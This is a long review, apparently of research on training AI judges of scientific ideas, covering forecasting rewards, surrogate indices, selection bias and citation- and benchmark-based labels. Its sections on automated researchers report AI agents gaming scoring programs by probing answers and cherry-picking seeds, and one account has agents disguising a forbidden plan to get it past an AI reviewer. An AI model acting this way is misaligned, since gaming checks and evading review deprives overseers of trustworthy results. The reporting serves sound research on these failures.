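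Other experiments show that training can also improve the answers themselves. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions without fixed options, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. More than 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. After they removed these leaks, training improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy and calibration. The model's Brier score was better than that of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions.

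Chandak and colleagues also had to change the reward. Their version of the Brier score gives 0 to a model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with 10% confidence scores only 0.01 on average. The model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence accurately. A judge of research ideas may need a similar incentive, since the correct explanation of a result often seems unlikely at first.

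In these projects the model forecasts from material that a program has already collected. Ye and colleagues also train their model to search for news. They ask about the same event on several dates, limit each search to news available by that date, and score every forecast against the event's eventual outcome. This produced 3,965 training cases from 1,028 events. The cases aren't independent, because all the forecasts for an event share its outcome, but they expose the model to thin, early evidence as well as later evidence.

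Training on several dates per event raised the share of held-out events for which the model's top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. It also lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. The Brier score here is the sum of squared errors over all the options, with a maximum of 2. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which is encouraging for research, where the useful judgments come early.

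Ye and colleagues then separated searching from forecasting by giving different models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original model's in this test. Articles that the trained model had found improved the score of whichever model read them by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a little from finding better evidence.

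Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, using over 2,100 Polymarket questions. It effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, finishing just ahead with a score of 0.254 to 0.256. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. The model's main achievement is that it runs at about 5% of the cost of Opus 4.5.

### When the outcome takes years

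Nobody can backtest a new kind of research on outcomes ten years away, and old cases may come from a field that has since changed. Economists face a similar problem with job training and schools, where the outcome they care about may be earnings decades later. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early signs into one prediction of the long-term outcome, then estimate how a programme changes that prediction.

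Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether requiring a one-week pilot study makes its projects more likely to produce methods that people still use after five years. It has two early signs: whether another team replicates the result within a year, and whether another team adopts the method within a year. Among old projects, replication goes with a 20-point higher chance of long-term use, and adoption with a 30-point higher chance. The laboratory now requires the pilot for a random half of its new projects. After a year, the pilot has raised the replication rate by 10 points and the adoption rate by 5. The estimated effect on long-term use is

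0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 percentage points

and the laboratory has it four years early.

This works only under three conditions. The laboratory has to assign the pilot at random, or at least in a way unrelated to how good the projects are. The early signs have to predict long-term use equally well in old and new projects. And the pilot has to affect long-term use only through the early signs, so that once we know whether a project was replicated and adopted, also knowing whether it had a pilot doesn't help us predict its long-term use. If pilots also discourage researchers from attempting ambitious projects that take three years to catch on, the estimate misses that harm.

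The last condition is often doubtful. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. They also point out that the condition can't be tested when the programme and the long-term outcome are recorded in separate datasets. Hidden causes are a further problem. For example, strong teams may get both quick replications and lasting use, and then the 20 points partly measure the team's strength. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) addresses the problem of hidden causes.

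Athey and colleagues tested the method using nine years of records from a California job-training programme. They withheld Riverside's long-term results and learned the link between early and late outcomes from three other places. The first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records were enough to estimate the true nine-year effect closely. The result is strong, but it covers one kind of programme in one state. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early signs that have predicted long-term effects in several studies, and research would need its own library.

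Technology companies have much more experience with this. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that early effects rarely reverse later. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve quality. When Facebook switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar content for some users, they were more active after one month but less active after two years. A research result that attracts attention quickly and then fails to hold up would follow the same pattern, so research may resemble these exceptions more than the typical experiment. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for choosing which early signs to use.

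Using the index to train a judge goes beyond what Athey and colleagues tested. Their method estimates the average effect of a programme, while a training label applies to one proposal. Training also rewards favouring proposals that will be easy to replicate or adopt, whether or not anyone will use them for long. The early signs may then stop predicting long-term use, which is another case of over-optimisation. A developer could treat the index as a provisional label, follow some projects to the end, and correct the labels as the real outcomes arrive.

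### Checks available before any outcome

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. If a judge gives an 80% chance that the monitoring tool passes an internal test, and a 50% chance that, if it passes, it still works after six months, then the chance that it does both must be 40%. If the judge answers 60%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but this check isn't enough to tell which.

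*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten such rules and measures a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, which guarantees a profit of at least 20 cents.

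Some checks predicted accuracy well across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested. Violations of the rule used in the monitoring example had a correlation above 0.9 with the models' Brier scores, though other rules provided little information. The checks that predict accuracy are useful for comparing judges on questions that won't resolve for years. But a forecaster that answers 50% to every question and to its opposite passes the simplest check perfectly, even though its answers provide no information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports that most of the models it covers do very well on two simple checks, so those checks no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones.

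Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent under the rules they had adjusted it for, but not under other rules, and they became no more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had more success by training on outcomes and consistency together. Their model takes the forecasts for a group of related questions, with the reasoning behind each, and revises them. The reward for accuracy uses only the original questions, while the penalty for contradictions also covers related questions whose outcomes nobody has recorded.

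This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced most contradictions by over 80%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model that reconciled the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their own model, it lowered the score by only 2.7%. A contradiction means that at least one forecast is wrong, but the model apparently needs the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which one to change.

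### Outcomes that nobody sees

An election happens regardless of what a model forecasts, so every forecast of it eventually gets a label, but a research proposal gets one only if someone runs it. When a judge decides which proposals to run, the ones it rejects get no label, so nobody can discover which rejections were mistakes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a simple example of the same problem. An office that sends a message to one department learns whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was.

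Suppose a judge ranks 1,000 proposals, the laboratory runs the top 100, and 60 succeed. This result alone doesn't show that the judge has any skill. If 60% of the rejected proposals would have succeeded too, picking at random would have worked just as well. The laboratory therefore also runs 45 of the other 900, chosen at random, and 9 of them (20%) succeed.

Counting only the proposals that someone ran gives a success rate of

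(60 + 9) / (100 + 45) = 48%

This is far too high for the whole set, because the judge's favourites make up 69% of the proposals run but only 10% of all the proposals. To correct for this, the laboratory can weight each case by one divided by its chance of being run. The top 100 were certain to run, so each counts once. Each of the others had a chance of 45 in 900, or 1 in 20, so each of the 45 counts 20 times. The corrected rate is

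(60 + 20 × 9) / 1,000 = 24%

The judge has some skill, since its favourites succeeded three times as often as the random sample of the rest. But the sample also suggests that about 180 of the rejected proposals would have worked, compared with 60 of those it chose. Without the sample, the laboratory would not have known about these missed proposals, and training on the top 100 alone could not teach the judge to recognise them. In training, the 45 random cases should get the same weight of 20.

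The large weights make the estimate noisy. With 45 random cases, the corrected rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 34%. More cases would narrow the range, but at up to $60,000 in computing per proposal, the 45 already cost up to $2.7 million. A laboratory that can run only fifty projects might reserve five for random picks. Each of those would then represent 191 proposals, and one more success among them would raise the estimated rate by 19 percentage points. The laboratory would have to combine results over many rounds, or run cheap pilots of the rejected proposals and rely on early signs despite their weaknesses.

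The laboratory also has to choose at random which rejected proposals to run. If staff pick the 45 that look most promising, the weights no longer correct the estimate, and the laboratory is likely to overrate the proposals it rejected. If a proposal has no chance of being run, no weight can make up for its missing outcome. A laboratory that wants to train or test its judge on results therefore has to run at least a small random sample of the proposals the judge rejects.

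## Learning from the results of experiments

Running 45 rejected proposals could cost a laboratory $2.7 million, but published papers already contain the results of thousands of experiments that other people paid for. A machine-learning paper usually compares its method with several earlier ones on benchmarks, which are standard tests that score each method. A developer can see from the results table which of two ideas worked better and use that as an outcome label.

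### From a results table to a label

Wen and colleagues built their pairs of ideas from papers at major AI conferences, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing most of the reading:

1. The model extracts the methods and their scores from each paper's results tables.
2. It describes each method without mentioning any results. Papers often describe earlier methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so for those the model works from the papers that introduced them.
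3. A program pairs two methods only if the same paper tested both, because different papers may use different settings.
4. The method that wins on more benchmarks becomes the right answer. Ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks drop out.

This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is 1 June 2024, and every test pair contains at least one idea published after that date, so the model can't remember the comparison. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was getting wrong whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high rate of successful attacks is good for an attack method but bad for a defence. Over four rounds of rechecking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Nobody checked the training pairs, so their error rate is probably 11% or higher.

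Fine-tuning on these pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%, counting an answer as correct only if the model got it right with the pair shown in both orders. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the pairs contain no simple giveaway, since a weaker model could have learned one too. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent research.

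The system also searches for related papers from before the cutoff. On 600 test pairs, summaries of whole papers raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning from 42.0% to 53.0%. Abstracts alone lowered it to 38.8% by biasing the model towards older ideas. Abstracts rarely include the detailed comparisons that would help with a prediction.

### How far ahead of the experts the judge is

On the 45 pairs that panels of five experts also judged, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the panels' majority verdict on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be from about 50% to 77%, and the panels' from about 35% to 63%. The best expert on each topic, picked after the results were in, averaged 60.0%. The system's results on the 1,585 test pairs leave little doubt that it has learned something, but its lead over experts is much less certain.

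Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts toward that majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts agreed only a little more often than chance, so they probably had no strong common view on most of these pairs.

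Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with its baseline (the existing method it was meant to beat). The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. It could not have remembered the outcomes of unpublished projects, but with only 33 pairs, the plausible range for its accuracy is about 47% to 78%. The score also depends on how many of the new ideas worked. If most of them failed, a judge that always chose the baseline would score well without any skill.

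### Leaderboards and a smaller model

Mule and colleagues used leaderboards, which are public rankings of methods on a single benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs from the site Papers with Code shortly before it shut down, and kept 869 for testing. Each label applies to one benchmark instead of a majority over several, which is useful because an idea can win on one benchmark and lose on another. For instance, one audio model ranked first on one sound-classification benchmark and much lower on another, and the trained judges predicted both results.

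The disadvantage is that the two ideas often come from different papers, so one may have scored higher because of a difference in model size or training data. Mule and colleagues also kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores. This leaves out the closest comparisons, as TASTE does.

One version of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained only to name the winner, and the other was trained to write out its reasoning first.

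| Judge | Main test | Other fields, 2024 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels alone | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.35% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The 30% starting score in the paper's abstract is for a different model, Llama 3.1. Training on labels raised that model's score only to 56.5%, so success depends on the starting model as well as the data.

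Qwen3-8B's 77.1% looks comparable to GPT-4.1's score but is weaker evidence of foresight, because Mule and colleagues separated the main test from the training data by idea and not by date. Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may therefore include papers that report the results. Mule and colleagues consider memorisation implausible because the model would need to have memorised thousands of comparisons, and because untrained models do so badly. However, training could teach a model to use partly memorised information, such as which methods became famous.

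The second test covers fields other than language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. The version trained on labels scored 45.7% there, slightly below the 50% that a judge with arbitrary but consistent preferences would get. On the main test, more than 85% of the trained models' verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. If that also held in the new fields, little more than half of the consistent verdicts were right. Training seems to have made the model's answers much more consistent in these fields, but hardly more accurate.

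The judges did better on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, which contain none of the ideas in the judges' training data. The version trained on labels scored 63.4% on these pairs, and the best reasoning version scored 67.5%. Skill learned from leaderboards evidently carries over to new pairs from conference papers, though not yet to every field.

The reasoning versions are easier to inspect, but their explanations aren't always meaningful. When Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, the model eventually stopped reasoning and wrote just enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer in the right format. After they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Training it first on a small set of explanations taken from papers fixed this. But for the version that did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs, the explanation was often just that one idea was more recent,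 even though the descriptions contained no dates.

### Shortcuts the judges might use

A judge can use recency as a shortcut because newer methods usually win in published comparisons. In Mule and colleagues' test pairs, the newer idea won 55% of the time and the older one 21%; in the rest, both ideas came from the same year. A judge that always picked the newer idea, and chose arbitrarily but consistently between ideas from the same year, would score about 67%, higher than GPT-5.

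The version trained on labels alone was right on 84.9% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 69.7% of those that the older idea won. A judge that always picked the newer idea would have got every pair in the second group wrong, so the model has clearly learned more than that. But it scored just 65.4% on pairs from the same year, which is probably the best guide to how useful it would be to a laboratory, whose thousand proposals are all new. Wen and colleagues found no such dependence on age in their own system.

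Description length matters less for judges trained on labels alone than for judges that reason first. Mule and colleagues' label-only judge was right 78.5% of the time when the winning idea had the longer description and 75.8% when it had the shorter one, compared with 77.4% and 64.7% for the judge that reasons first. Wen and colleagues also found a slight preference for longer ideas. In a third test, they added the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which did not substantially reduce their system's accuracy.

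They then had a language model suggest several hundred other features that might sway the system, and 289 of these were common enough to test. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs in which the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% of pairs in which it didn't. The gap was larger when the feature was being tailored to a specific task (80.6% versus 62.0%). Such features may help an idea succeed, so the gap doesn't prove that the system relies on superficial cues. However, human researchers wrote almost all of these ideas without knowing about the system. A model trained to get high scores from the system could make every idea sound specialised, and none of these tests measures how accurate the system would be then.

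### What published tables leave out

Researchers seldom publish a paper in which their own method does worse than the alternatives. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers usually publish only the final success and leave out the promising ideas that failed.

Suppose 1,000 projects each test a new method, and 200 of the methods beat their baselines. If 150 of the successes and 20 of the 800 failures appear in papers, then new methods win in 150 / 170 = 88% of the published comparisons, although the true rate is 20%. A judge trained on these papers would learn that new methods nearly always win. Nobody knows how many failures went unpublished, so we can't correct for this by weighting each case by its chance of being seen, as a laboratory can with its own random sample.

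The tables can also mislead about the comparisons they do contain. Researchers have more reason to improve their own method than a rival's, so some labels may reflect effort more than the quality of the idea. Comparisons between two older methods should be less biased, since nobody involved has a stake in which one wins. A developer could train on more of these comparisons, but they would still cover only ideas that were once successful enough to publish.

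### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

One way around publication bias is to assign ideas at random and report every result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system. Each of 43 researchers chose a topic, received one idea from it without knowing its source, and carried it out with few changes. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

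The table compares their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the ratings experts gave the ideas before anyone carried them out.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

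Before the experiments, the AI ideas were rated significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they were rated lower on all four, though 43 projects are too few to establish that they were worse. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas, and the difference was statistically significant on every measure.

Part of the reason is that experts who rated the proposals often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a project would be worthy of any conference if its experiments worked, but might not produce a paper if they didn't. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether a method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing power. The AI system's plans had also been less feasible. Six of its ideas had called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving those six out did not change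 the result.

The early ratings were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6, respectively, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. Still, a judge trained to reproduce the early ratings would have learned to prefer the AI ideas, a preference the experiments did not support.

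The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, so current models may show a smaller gap. The model's age is less of a reason to discount the finding that experts were poor at predicting which ideas would do well, because they were just as poor at predicting this for human ideas.

### Predicting results in the natural sciences

Conference tables and leaderboards suit machine learning, where many methods compete on the same tests. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and asks for the outcome. Answers take the form of a choice between options, a number or a short explanation. The 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. These scores aren't comparable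 with the 77% above, because many questions have no list of answers to guess from. The models are also about a year old.

The human experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, so at most a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating. But those are the cases in which a laboratory could consider skipping an experiment, and the models' ratings would not have helped to find them.

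Extracting labels from natural-science papers is also expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 expert hours on their questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. Training data needs less care than a clean test set, and Wen and colleagues' automatic extraction shows that developers can tolerate some errors in it. Developers who use published outcomes don't have to pay for the experiments, but they may still have to pay experts.

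### When the result arrives within hours

Some machine-learning experiments finish in hours, so a researcher can recover from a bad first guess. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal around such experiments. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program and runs it on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The model then reads the results and chooses the next experiment. This cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed.

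The 24 human experts used the same coding agent and had the same limits. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, its efficiency relative to the expert is 40 / 20 = 2. If it never reaches that score, and the expert needed 10 hours to match the model's best result, the model's efficiency is 10 / 40 = 0.25.

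Claude Opus 5.5's average of 2.3 is uncertain, mainly because efficiency on single tasks often differs by orders of magnitude, but even the low end of its 95% interval, 1.15, is better than the best human attempts. Each run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts', which measure the quality of the end result, have doubled only about every 15 months.

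The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models also relied on combining and adapting known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. But the human solutions had none either, so the tasks may not require invention.

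Every task provides a reliable score after each experiment, which most real research doesn't. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all the scores. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and both models were still compared with experts who had seen their own scores. Without scores, the models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

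Fast experiments also provide plenty of labels for prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs, given the earlier results, and divided each error by the typical change between one experiment and the next. Predicting no change gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between repeated runs sets a minimum of about 0.21. The best models' errors are about halfway between the two. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before the results came in. A developer could score such predictions within hours, much sooner than most research forecasts, and use them for training.

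### Automated researchers and the scores they pursue

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic let nine AI agents choose and run experiments on an AI alignment problem, how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This resembles the problem people face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is again the performance gap recovered, where 0 is the weak teacher's performance and 1 is the strong model's performance when trained with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

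The agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted. They changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out which answer was correct. They also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In mathematics, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right, and in programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked. These last two tricks made the weak teacher's labels unnecessary, which defeated the purpose of the research. Limiting submissions prevented the abuse only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

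Results on new problems are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The agents had developed their methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of these methods on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's training of Claude Sonnet 4, where it gave a half-point improvement, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that the signal they drew from the model was too weak, and they tried only one way of drawing it.

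A later experiment protected the score much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement on each, so a method that achieved no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not carry over.

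For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%. But the researchers could not improve their ideas through repeated testing, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Selecting the highest score also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the best would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

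They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. When a test takes half an hour, a good starting idea apparently matters less because the agents can soon replace a poor one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly found that their agents did worse when they had to follow a long list of specific ideas written in advance, partly because many that sounded convincing didn't work. They question whether such problems require taste at all, or just trying a sufficiently varied set of ideas. A laboratory whose projects take four months can't rely on trying many ideas instead of judging which are promising.

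Chen and colleagues detected cheating by AI agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. According to an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by luck. In others, the agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method.

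Damage that the score doesn't measure is harder to notice. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their check reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed this check, yet they lowered the instruction-following score on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but drops on all ten problems suggest real harm.

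## Learning from citations and publication records

Benchmark scores exist only for research that competes on benchmarks. A new theorem or a theory in sociology never gets one, but once it is published, there are other records, such as which journal accepted it and how many later papers cite it. Developers can easily collect these records for almost any field. But they show how other people responded to the work, which is only indirect evidence of how good the idea was.

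### Training a judge to pick the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues call the process behind their citation judge and idea generator reinforcement learning from community feedback. The judge's training works as follows:

1. They take 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal.
2. They pair papers from the same subfield and a similar date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others.
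3. They keep a pair only if the more cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 30 and 20 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 doesn't.
4. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, with a reward for each correct one.

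This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. The 1,000 test pairs are clearer cases, in which the more cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting an answer as correct only if it was right with the papers shown in both orders. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. With 1,000 pairs, that is effectively a tie, so training brought a fairly small open model level with a strong commercial one.

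The table shows how the same 30-billion-parameter judge did on other tests.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

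The original Qwen3 model came out on 30 July 2025, so it can't have been trained on the papers from September onwards. Memory therefore doesn't explain the improvement on those papers.

Tong and colleagues also trained a version on computer science alone. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 for the version trained on all fields. The computer science version had only about a tenth as many training pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

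The high score on ICLR reviews was measured on easy pairs. Tong and colleagues dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by average rating. The two papers in a typical pair are 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. A judge that can tell such papers apart may still do poorly on the borderline cases that make reviewing difficult.

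Two further tests check whether the judge has only learned to recognise famous researchers or popular topics. One uses 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair coming from the same computer science professor, quarter and subfield. The other uses 245 pairs on closely related topics, chosen by a text-similarity model. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across the two tests and both Qwen3 models. An author's reputation or broad topic therefore can't explain most of what the judge learned, although papers on similar topics can still differ in how fashionable they are.

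A larger concern is that abstracts usually report how the experiments turned out. The judge therefore often has evidence that a laboratory choosing among proposals would lack. *TastyBench*, a small test of untrained models from late 2025, removes the results. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, and ranks them by citation velocity. This is the slope b of the straight line that best fits a paper's citations over time:

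citations(t) = a + b × t

A paper's velocity is the number of citations it gains per month. The judge compares short descriptions of the papers two at a time, and its choices determine an Elo rating for each paper, as wins and losses do for chess players. The judge's score is the correlation between its ranking and the true one, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. Even if that score covers all 38 papers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.72. *TastyBench* has no human scores for comparison. Its papers all address one topic and may have similar citation rates, so it's a harder test than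 the one on which GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. The two results are compatible, but they suggest that a high score on finished abstracts is weak evidence of skill at judging ideas alone.

### Rewarding ideas by their win rate

The idea generator of Tong and colleagues reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up, written as a title and abstract. It writes eight ideas for each paper, and the trained judge compares every pair of them. With G ideas in a group, the reward for idea i is its win rate:

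reward of idea i = (1 / (G − 1)) × sum of s(i, j) over all other ideas j

where s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose there are four ideas. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats only D. Each idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, so the rewards are 3/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives A +1.34, B +0.45, C −0.45 and D −1.34. If the judge's preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D, then A, B and C each get 2/3. Training then pushes the generator away from D without favouring any one of A, B and C over the other two.

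The average reward is always 0.5 because every comparison has exactly one winner. Four poor ideas therefore get the same set of rewards as four excellent ones. The generator learns to write ideas that the judge prefers to its other attempts, but the reward doesn't measure whether any of them is good enough to pursue.

To test the generator, Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas would receive more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 papers. A generator trained with an untrained judge as its reward model won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement over an even 50% required no citation labels. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points when the starting papers came from later in 2025.

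A panel of AI models graded the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by showing that it picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But people wrote those papers without trying to score well with a language model, whereas the generator was trained on a language model's preferences. If the panel shares some of those preferences, it could reward the over-optimisation it should detect.

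Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object to training the judge this way because a label showing only which paper has more citations discards the size of the difference. They add that the two papers rarely pursue the same goal, so the judge can rely on a topic's popularity or the way an abstract describes its results. They instead extract a research goal and an idea from each computer science paper, leave out the results, and sort the papers into five levels by citations per year. The lowest level is below about one citation every three years, and the highest starts at 40 per year.

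The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 35,000 papers, named the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one level 90.6% of the time. This is better evidence about bare ideas, but popular topics are still a problem. The levels compare papers from all of computer science, so a judge can do well by recognising which areas attract many citations.

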